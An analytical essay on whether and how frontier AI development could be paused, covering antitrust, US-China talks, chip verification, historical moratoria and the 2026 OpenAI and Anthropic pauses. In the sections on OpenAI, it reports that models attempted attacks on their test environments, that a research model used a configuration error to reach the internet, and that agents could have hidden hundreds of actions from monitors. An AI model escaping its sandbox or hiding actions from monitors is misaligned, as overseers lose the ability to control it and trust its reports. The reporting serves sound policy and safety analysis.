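Safety is a poor defence against an antitrust charge. In the 1970s an American engineers' society barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the idea that competition itself could be an unreasonable danger. Lawyers for the AI companies could reply that a pause would leave existing models on sale, and that courts accept many joint safety standards. But a company relying on those arguments would be taking a large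 risk, because a judge might reject them.

Competitors have lawful ways to coordinate a halt, most of which involve the government. They may lobby together for a law, which is roughly what the signatories of the July petition did. They can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would sue them. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. His administration used it in 2020 to coordinate supplies of masks and other medical equipment. So the companies need an administration that opposes "brakes" to at least tolerate their agreement.

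An agreement among American companies would also leave Chinese developers free to continue. In early 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. If that still holds, American companies could stop for a few months and keep most of their lead. They may be able to stop for longer, because some Chinese developers learn from the outputs of American models and would have fewer new models to learn from. A halt of several years would need China to take part.

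### Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington, where the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue in November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

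The aims were modest. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said before the November summit that the two sides would share methods of testing models and be able to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, two days before the summit, neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

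Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI. It is unclear whether their officials also held the promised exchange. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement issued after the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The reported agreement resembles the understanding Xi reached with Joe Biden in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither limits AI training.

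Xi told Trump that China and the United States should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). In 2025 China had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. These statements are friendlier to international rules than Trump's, but in them China doesn't ask any developer to train less, so they don't show whether Beijing would prefer a joint halt to a race. The Chinese government objected when the US Commerce Department, three days before the two leaders met, further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres.

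Washington's preference is clearer. After the summit Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations", but not any that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". He also said that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's abbreviation for superintelligence (Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*). Bessent said the United States "must stay ahead", and that its own laboratories were the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. These statements place the current American government in the "no deal" column, with no incentive to accept even a halt that inspectors could enforce perfectly.

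The American lead is larger in chips than in AI models. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites estimates that Huawei, China's main AI chip maker, will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 units of an advanced Nvidia chip in 2026. The American figure is about 6.89 million, so Huawei's output would be about 1% to 2% of the American total.

A country's lead can make a joint halt more or less attractive to it. In 1958 Killian's committee thought a test ban would preserve the American advantage, which was a reason to accept one. Trump treats the American lead in AI as a reason to carry on. China's problem is that a freeze at present levels would hold it in second place. *AI breakout time* (2026), a proposal written for the September summit, considers letting the laggards catch up before everyone stops, which the current American government would presumably refuse.

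Supporters of export controls see them as leverage because they think China will agree to stop only if it is losing. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) doubts that hardware controls alone can prevent China from developing advanced AI. Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they may buy, while trying to build their own supply (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). If they succeed, Washington will have less to bargain with, and inspectors will have a separate Chinese supply chain to watch.

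Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### Following the chips

Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping to a halt. For AI it centres on chips, because code and data are easy to copy and hide, while advanced chips are physical objects that very few companies can make. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the bottlenecks. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to fast memory. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make that memory. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* puts the price of each machine at about $200 million and notes that the machines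 have remote kill switches, meant for use if Taiwan is invaded.

Secret factories are therefore unlikely for now, and legal ones are slow to build. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) reports that chip supply already limits how fast companies can add computing capacity, and that new manufacturing capacity takes years. Unlike France in 1960, which could build a bomb with its own reactors and engineers, a country outside an AI agreement would have to buy its chips from the same few suppliers, who could refuse to sell.

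Once the chips leave the factory, inspectors need to know where they are and what they are used for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that governments can be confident no secret development is under way if they can account for nearly all AI chips and verify that these are being used for something else. This is a demanding standard, and the researchers have little reason to exaggerate the obstacles, because MIRI favours a halt.

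Locating the chips is the easier part. Manufacturers could report every sale, inspectors could count chips in registered data centres, and future chips could carry hardware that proves where they are. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would make American companies check the location of chips they export.

Licensing would go further by making a chip useless without permission. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a design with thousands of small security circuits spread across each chip. Each circuit generates a random number, which the owner sends to a licensing authority. The authority signs the number with a secret key and returns it. The circuit checks the signature and adds to an allowance, which falls with every operation the chip performs. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit blocks the part of the chip's ordinary work that it controls. A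 thief would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the chip. Ten thousand circuits would take up about 0.5% of a chip's area. The system could also require several parties to approve a licence, so that neither Washington nor Beijing could grant one alone.

This design does not exist in any chip yet, a common problem among measures proposed for a halt. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, also from MIRI, graded 35 measures by how ready the technology was. They graded 15 high, meaning no technical hurdle remained, 12 medium, and eight low, meaning nobody had even a working prototype. The measures graded high were things officials could do with staff and legal authority, such as tracking shipments, inspecting data centres and verifiably shutting chip factories. Location tracking and usage controls built into chips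 were graded low. Most of the halt plans they examined depended on at least some measures graded low.

A moratorium on making new AI chips would need the least new technology to verify, since rivals could check from satellite images and electricity use that a few dozen factories were idle. Checking how existing data centres are used is harder, because a building full of chips looks much the same from outside whether the chips are training a model or answering customers. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Oxford researchers, estimates that governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would have to install special monitoring hardware and build a data centre, trusted by both sides, to check the results. In 1958 the experts designed their network for detecting nuclear tests in less than eight weeks, but their instruments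 could pick up a test from another continent.

### Hidden sites, old chips and better methods

Undeclared sites, existing chips, and algorithms that need fewer chips could defeat these measures. The table assesses the main measures against these problems.

| Measure | Hidden sites | Chips already in use | Better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting declared data centres | Misses them | Covers the declared ones | Inspectors can lower the limit, but only where they have access |
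| Tracking new chips from the factory | Keeps new chips out of them | No help | Still works |
| Off-switches in new chips | New chips there would stop | Little help, though a weaker software version might be possible | Still works |
| Halting chip production | Stops them from growing | No help until the chips wear out | Developers can do more with what they have |
| Monitoring AI research | Misses secret teams | Needs nearly all of them under watch | Slows progress if researchers comply |

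The column on existing chips is the weakest. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that older chips would run for years with few guarantees or none. About 20.2 million frontier AI chips already exist, according to the Epoch AI figures that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. Epoch has identified the buildings that house 15% of them. That share understates what governments could find, because Epoch looked only for large sites and used mostly public sources. Epoch also traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Another 1.12 million were in China, and the remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners.

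Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but perhaps averages a third of that over a long training run. At that speed, 10,000 of them would take about five weeks to reach 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill. A site near the 10-megawatt detection limit could therefore pass that threshold before anyone noticed the building.

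A 2026 paper on a "hardwired pause" makes the most optimistic estimate, claiming that governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of AI chips. Even if that is right, 0.1% of 20.2 million is about 20,000 chips. If those chips were as fast as H100s and gathered in one place, they would reach the compute threshold in less than three weeks. But Epoch estimated that the largest training runs of 2025 used about 50 times that much compute, which would take the hidden chips more than two years. Control on that scale would probably stop a secret project from overtaking the frontier, but it would not stop every violation of the bill.

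Locating 99.9% of chips would be hard. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) says it is structurally very difficult to check how buyers in China use imported chips, because the buyers can redirect them after import and hide behind shell companies. China would have similar trouble trusting American declarations. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that governments limit direct sales to small buyers and offer them remote access to large data centres, because chips scattered among many owners are much harder to gather up later.

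Better algorithms gradually weaken all of these calculations. If the compute needed for a given result keeps falling to a third each year, a job that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 370 in three years, few enough to fit in an ordinary office building. Hidden sites could also work together. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion adjustable numbers, small by frontier standards, on computers spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden capacity will become unworkable first, while tracking new chips and watching known sites will stay workable for longer.

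Governments could try to slow progress in the algorithms themselves. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes automatic checks on the code that monitored chips run, and on whether people use existing models to do banned research. But running a model takes relatively few chips, so the checks on model use would give confidence only if they covered nearly every cluster of chips. They would also let one government look into another's laboratories, much as Soviet delegates feared in Geneva.

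A halt can hold even if verification is imperfect. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from enough material for a bomb, so that other governments would have time to react if it cheated. *AI breakout time* applies the same idea to chips. In the payoff table, a long breakout time raises p, the probability that a rival discovers the cheating before the cheater benefits. Registering and inspecting existing chips might be enough for a halt of a year or two, but would be a weak basis for a ten-year halt.

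### Grade: partly present between companies, missing between states

As of December 2026, the leading American companies partly meet this condition. Hassabis and Amodei have said they would stop if their rivals did, Altman and Musk have backed the idea of pacing, and two companies have promised to admit outside evaluators. But Meta has not accepted the need for a joint slowdown, competition law discourages formal agreements, and no company has accepted a limit that another company could check. These commitments might support a pause of a few months, but not a long one that left Chinese developers free to overtake the American companies. Written clearance from the Justice Department for a joint agreement and a published limit on training runs would justify a higher grade.

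The United States and China do not meet this condition. They have a dialogue, an incident channel with no published procedures and an unwritten understanding about military decisions. The American government says it wants to win the AI race, and the Chinese government has not said it would give up the race. Verification is a smaller obstacle than the lack of commitment to stop, because governments could begin registering chips and inspecting large data centres with existing methods. They could not yet rule out hidden sites, and doing so gets harder each year they wait.

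## Checking what a halt covers and how long it lasts

Governments and companies write the announcements of their own halts, so they choose what to include. Similar work may carry on next door, and the halt may end before anyone outside notices. Four questions help in judging one:

1. What stops? The answer should name an activity that an outsider could recognise, such as exploding a bomb or approving a crop.
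2. What similar work continues? People, money and equipment tend to move to the nearest activity that remains legal.
3. Who decides when it ends? If one party can end it alone, it lasts only as long as that party wants.
4. What remains afterwards? Some halts leave laws behind them, and others leave a queue of postponed work.

### More warheads, and then more tests

The 1958 suspension stopped nuclear explosions, apart from the tiny ones Eisenhower allowed in safety experiments, but it let countries keep building warheads. The American stockpile grew from about 7,300 warheads in 1958 to about 22,200 in 1961, because factories could keep producing designs that scientists had already tested.

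Any of the three governments could end the suspension alone. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, and the Soviet government had promised that August to hold off only as long as the Western powers did. In July 1961 Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that tests would start again. Moscow announced this at the end of August, a day or two before the first explosion on 1 September. In the next ten weeks the Soviet Union set off more than 50 bombs, one of them with the force of about 50 million tonnes of TNT. Preparing that many tests takes more than two days, but the suspension did not cover preparations, so the Soviet Union could make them while still complying.

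The 1963 treaty has lasted much longer. It has no end date, a country must give three months' notice to leave, and none of the three original parties has tested in the atmosphere since. But the treaty left underground tests legal, and the three governments exploded about twice as many bombs after 1963 as before. Counts differ slightly, mainly depending on whether bombs fired together are counted as one test.

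| Country | Tests to the end of 1963 | Tests from 1964 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 347 | 683 |
| Soviet Union | 221 | 494 |
| Britain | 23 | 22 |

The United States averaged about 24 tests a year from 1964 until its last one in 1992, the same as from 1951 to 1958. Weapons designers used the later tests to develop new warheads, including the small ones that let a single missile hit several targets. The treaty still allowed some fallout, because it forbade an underground test only if radioactive debris crossed a border. In December 1970 an underground test in Nevada, code-named Baneberry, split the ground and sent a radioactive cloud high over the desert. France and China, which had not signed, tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

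Strontium-90 in milk still fell sharply after the mid-1960s, so parents who had campaigned about milk got most of what they wanted. Campaigners who wanted to stop the development of new weapons got very little.

### Europe's rules lasted longer than its moratorium

The EU's moratorium stopped new approvals but left old ones in force. Traders kept importing the GM soya and maize approved before October 1998, mostly for animal feed. The EU was buying more than 30 million tonnes of soya beans and meal a year. Companies could also sell some foods made from GM crops, such as refined oil, by notifying the Commission that they were equivalent to conventional foods.

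The EU went beyond the labelling and tracing rules that the five governments had demanded. A 2001 directive limited each approval to ten years and required companies to monitor a crop once it was on sale. Two regulations in 2003 required food companies to label any ingredient that was more than 0.9% genetically modified, including refined oil in which no altered DNA could be found, and every business in the supply chain to record where GM material came from and where it went. Meat, milk and eggs from animals fed on GM crops needed no label, so the largest use of GM crops in Europe was not visible to shoppers.

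Even with the new rules in place, ministers could not agree to approve anything, and the Commission restarted approvals on its own in May 2004. Two years later a World Trade Organization panel found that the moratorium had caused "undue delay" in approvals, which breaks the trade rules on food safety. It found the same for 24 of the 27 individual applications it examined. It also faulted six countries for banning approved crops without an adequate risk assessment. The panel did not judge whether GM food was safe, and it recommended no action on the general moratorium because that had already ended.

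The moratorium lasted less than five years, but its end changed little for European farmers, and most of the EU still grows no GM crops. The Commission has since approved dozens of GM crops for import, but the only new one it cleared for growing was a starch potato in 2010, and an EU court annulled that approval three years later. In 2018 farmers grew about 120,000 hectares of GM maize, nearly all of it in Spain. That was roughly 0.1% of the EU's arable land. A 2015 directive let governments ban cultivation without proving a risk, and seventeen countries and regions of two others used it.

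A halt that defines its target by technique, as the EU's GM rules do, needs revision every time the technique changes. Scientists can now use gene editing to alter a plant's own DNA without inserting a gene from another species, which few people had in mind in 1999. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice decided that the GM rules covered these plants too. In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to loosen the rules for plants made with what the EU calls new genomic techniques. Once both sides formally adopt the agreement, plants with changes that conventional breeding could also produce will be exempt from most GM rules, though their seeds will need a label. Plants altered to tolerate weedkillers will not qualify for the exemption.

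### OpenAI stopped three times in three months

OpenAI's suspensions in the summer of 2026 mostly concerned reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards it for success. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July, the company stopped running its frontier models on research computers where the models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then let this work resume case by case. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a larger stop, in which the company had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release and was still holding its biggest planned run.

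| Halt | What stopped | What went on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from July | Running frontier models on research computers with code or internet tools | Work that did not need them |
| OpenAI, disclosed 18 August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models for release; the largest run until 28 August | Smaller training runs and tests |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | Sales of released models |
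| Anthropic, November to January or later | Pretraining of the next frontier model | Smaller research and sales |

OpenAI alone decided when each of its halts ended. It restarted the large run on 28 August, and four days later it judged its next model, Astra, safe enough to release, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Part of its evidence came from simulated tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding computer systems instead of doing their assigned task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted an attack in 56% of the tests, and Astra did so in none.

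The restart lasted 23 days. On 20 September, OpenAI paused again because a research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the length of this second pause as 11 days. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. Anyone following the company's announcements would have believed for three weeks after training resumed that the pause was still on.

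Some of the changes outlast the pauses. OpenAI now isolates risky work more strictly and runs automatic monitors over its models' reasoning and actions. In August it estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered, which is a small but permanent constraint. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, partly checked these measures in a pilot review and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting its safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations had not verified the repairs.

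### Anthropic's missing weeks

Anthropic postponed a more basic step, pretraining, which gives a model its general abilities. Delaying it delays everything built on the new model. Amodei said the company would use the six weeks or more to protect the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Amodei is moving more than 100 technical staff to this work from frontier model teams. Moving them may slow the company more than the length of the delay suggests.

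Smaller research projects continue. According to UA.News, Amodei acknowledged in a note to his essay that these projects would make up for some of the delay, though far from all of it. When pretraining starts, it will also benefit from whatever they have found.

Anthropic can extend the delay in January if it isn't satisfied with its security, but it makes that judgment itself. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critic's blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. Outsiders therefore can't check how long the delay is. The post also reports that Anthropic told investors about a delay of "more than a month" in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October. Because a false prospectus carries legal risk, the blogger accepts that the company did delay something. The filing date also means that Anthropic had made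 the decision at least five weeks before Amodei presented it to the public.

Alongside the delay, Anthropic has begun waiting 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to make later models more capable. It may use the model for safety and security research immediately, and it decides which research counts as safety work. Amodei calls the voluntary measures experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

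Even a commitment that sounds permanent can change. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' abilities outran its ability to control them. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it weakened that promise in February 2026 on the grounds that a developer pausing alone might not make the world safer. Nine months later, Anthropic was delaying a model alone. No outsider could have prevented the first decision or required the second.

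### Did the public have anything to do with it?

OpenAI attributed the August pause to its internal safety policy, which committed it to stop development if a model reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. It had found that Astra might reach that level. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the break-in had made them more urgent (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). Fortune also noted that the company's talk of "pacing" echoed a public letter signed by safety experts. If the letter did influence the pause, that would be pressure from people in the industry, and the pause would not count as won by a public campaign.

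Amodei gave similar reasons. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that he had become convinced over the previous few months, partly because AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer. Companies, like ministers, may give the reasons they want people to believe, but the dates support these reasons. Most Americans already wanted slower AI development in 2023, and neither company stopped anything then. The pauses came later, after events inside the laboratories.

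Political pressure better explains the companies' requests for regulation. Sanders and Casar published the summary of their bill on 3 September. Six days later, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI wanted to work with Congress on mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do. Amodei published his own outline of a law on 30 November, four weeks after the midterms. A company that expects Congress to act has good reason to propose a law it can accept. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has accused Anthropic of seeking rules that would hold back its competitors. But Anthropic asked for regulation long before 2026, which weakens the case that voters forced it to. The companies' internal messages would settle the question, much as Dulles's minutes did for 1958, and Democratic committee chairs will be able to demand those messages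 starting in January.

### The proposals of 30 November

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a halt outright. Stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", he writes, because authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great and he believes companies can build it safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He wants developers to slow down, and proposes five principles for a federal law:

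- Risk assessment: companies would assess a frontier model when they begin training it, when they start using it internally and when they release it, and would publish serious incidents.
- Testing and auditing: government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons and loss of human control.
- Embedded evaluators: independent experts would work inside each company with access close to an employee's, as bank supervisors do.
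- A speed limit on self-improvement: a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and an agency could extend the wait.
- Pacing: an agency could block training or deployment above a set level of capability unless the safeguards were good enough for that level.

Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that the power to block would cover a company's own use of a model as well as its release. No American official can do that much now, and campaigners would have someone to press for a refusal. Companies could still proceed unless an official found a danger and issued an order.

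Amodei wants the law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause carelessly. UA.News reports that a draft bill Anthropic had been promoting leaked in October, and that one of the company's chief lobbyists promised to revise it, including the question of whether it would override state law.

The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei on state law and liability, but doubts that the tests and assessments would constrain companies, because a company could write a reassuring report if it wanted to, and AI companies already test their models before release. He adds that the evaluators now working inside the companies have not received the full access they were promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. He also wants Amodei to say whether a pause would be desirable if every country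 and company joined it, a question Amodei's essay avoids.

OpenAI replied within hours. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise over time, and a developer would have to prove its safeguards are adequate before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman would first check whether people can still monitor what the model is doing, because that has become harder as models have improved. The company would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Altman called the limits a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

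Altman and Brockman do not explain who would enforce the thresholds, what part governments would play, or what would happen to a company that crossed one without permission. They complain that OpenAI paused in September at a "real competitive cost" without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. Lehane's September request for mandatory rules may fill the gap, but OpenAI has not combined the two ideas into one proposal.

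### What a capability limit would measure

OpenAI suggests basing its thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower scores are better. Suppose a model gave two words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 before reading them. The product of these is 1/16. For two words, perplexity is the square root of the inverse, which is 4. This means the model was as uncertain on average as someone choosing among four equally likely words.

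Perplexity is useful as an early warning because a company can calculate it at any point in pretraining with little compute. But the score depends on the test text and on how the model divides words into pieces. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that laboratories calculate it differently, so their figures are hard to compare. Perplexity could also miss much of the danger. Reinforcement learning can make a model far better at breaking into computers without improving its ability to predict text, so a perplexity threshold might not register the kind of hacking ability that led OpenAI to pause in August.

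Direct tests of dangerous abilities come closer to measuring what people fear, but their results come late and the tests become less reliable over time. OpenAI did not have preliminary evidence of Astra's hacking ability until 7 August, when the model already existed, and confirmed it on 1 September. Astra scored 100% on an existing test of turning known software flaws into attacks. OpenAI suspected that some of the answers had been in the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. A regulator would also have to keep writing new tests and keep them secret from the companies.

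Regulators could apply a compute limit before training starts, because a developer has to plan how many chips to use and for how long. Inspectors can also check compliance by tracking the chips. But compute is only an indirect measure of a model's capabilities. Amodei prefers capability thresholds, though he has not proposed values for them.

### How a fixed compute limit erodes

If methods keep improving threefold a year, a developer who stays at the same legal limit can reach an effective compute of three times that limit after one year, nine times after two and 27 times after three. The table starts from the 10²⁵ operations at which the Sanders–Casar pause would begin.

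| Years after the limit takes effect | Effective compute if the limit stays at 10²⁵ | Limit that would hold effective compute steady |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 3.7 × 10²³ |

The largest training runs of 2025 used about 50 times the bill's threshold. At this rate, a developer could match them without breaking the halt in a little over three and a half years. If the halt slowed research so that methods improved only threefold every two years, this would take about seven years.

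Officials can keep up by lowering the limit, and the bill would let the new department do so every year. But each reduction extends the limit to smaller developers. If renting a chip as fast as an H100 costs $3 an hour, a run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $25 million, which few organisations would spend on one model. A run at the third-year limit of 3.7 × 10²³ would cost a little over $900,000, which universities and thousands of ordinary companies could afford. The department would start by watching a handful of developers and end up having to watch all of them, and many could reasonably complain that their models were harmless.

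*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of limit. Its simplest option is a full pause, enforced by making companies use all their compute to serve customers. A milder version would reserve 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for anything else. Companies would have to publish the code and results from the 25%, with few exceptions, so auditors would not have to judge what counts as safety research. Rivals would benefit from any capabilities work disguised as safety research. This is a better answer than Anthropic's 14-day rule, which leaves that judgement to the company. The government would then measure the models' abilities and change the percentages if progress was too fast.

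Percentage limits also loosen as companies add chips. If a company doubles its stock, 5% of the new total equals 10% of the old one, so officials would need to lower the percentages as data centres grew. Lifland and colleagues also suggest letting companies use a model for AI research only when it is perhaps nine months old, at least three times the initial wait Amodei proposes. In the long run, they would prefer to cap the risk itself, for example at a 1% chance per month of human extinction or a similar catastrophe. If a company stayed at that cap for a year, the total chance would be about 11%. They concede that such estimates are subjective and that an incompetent or ill-intentioned government could misuse them.
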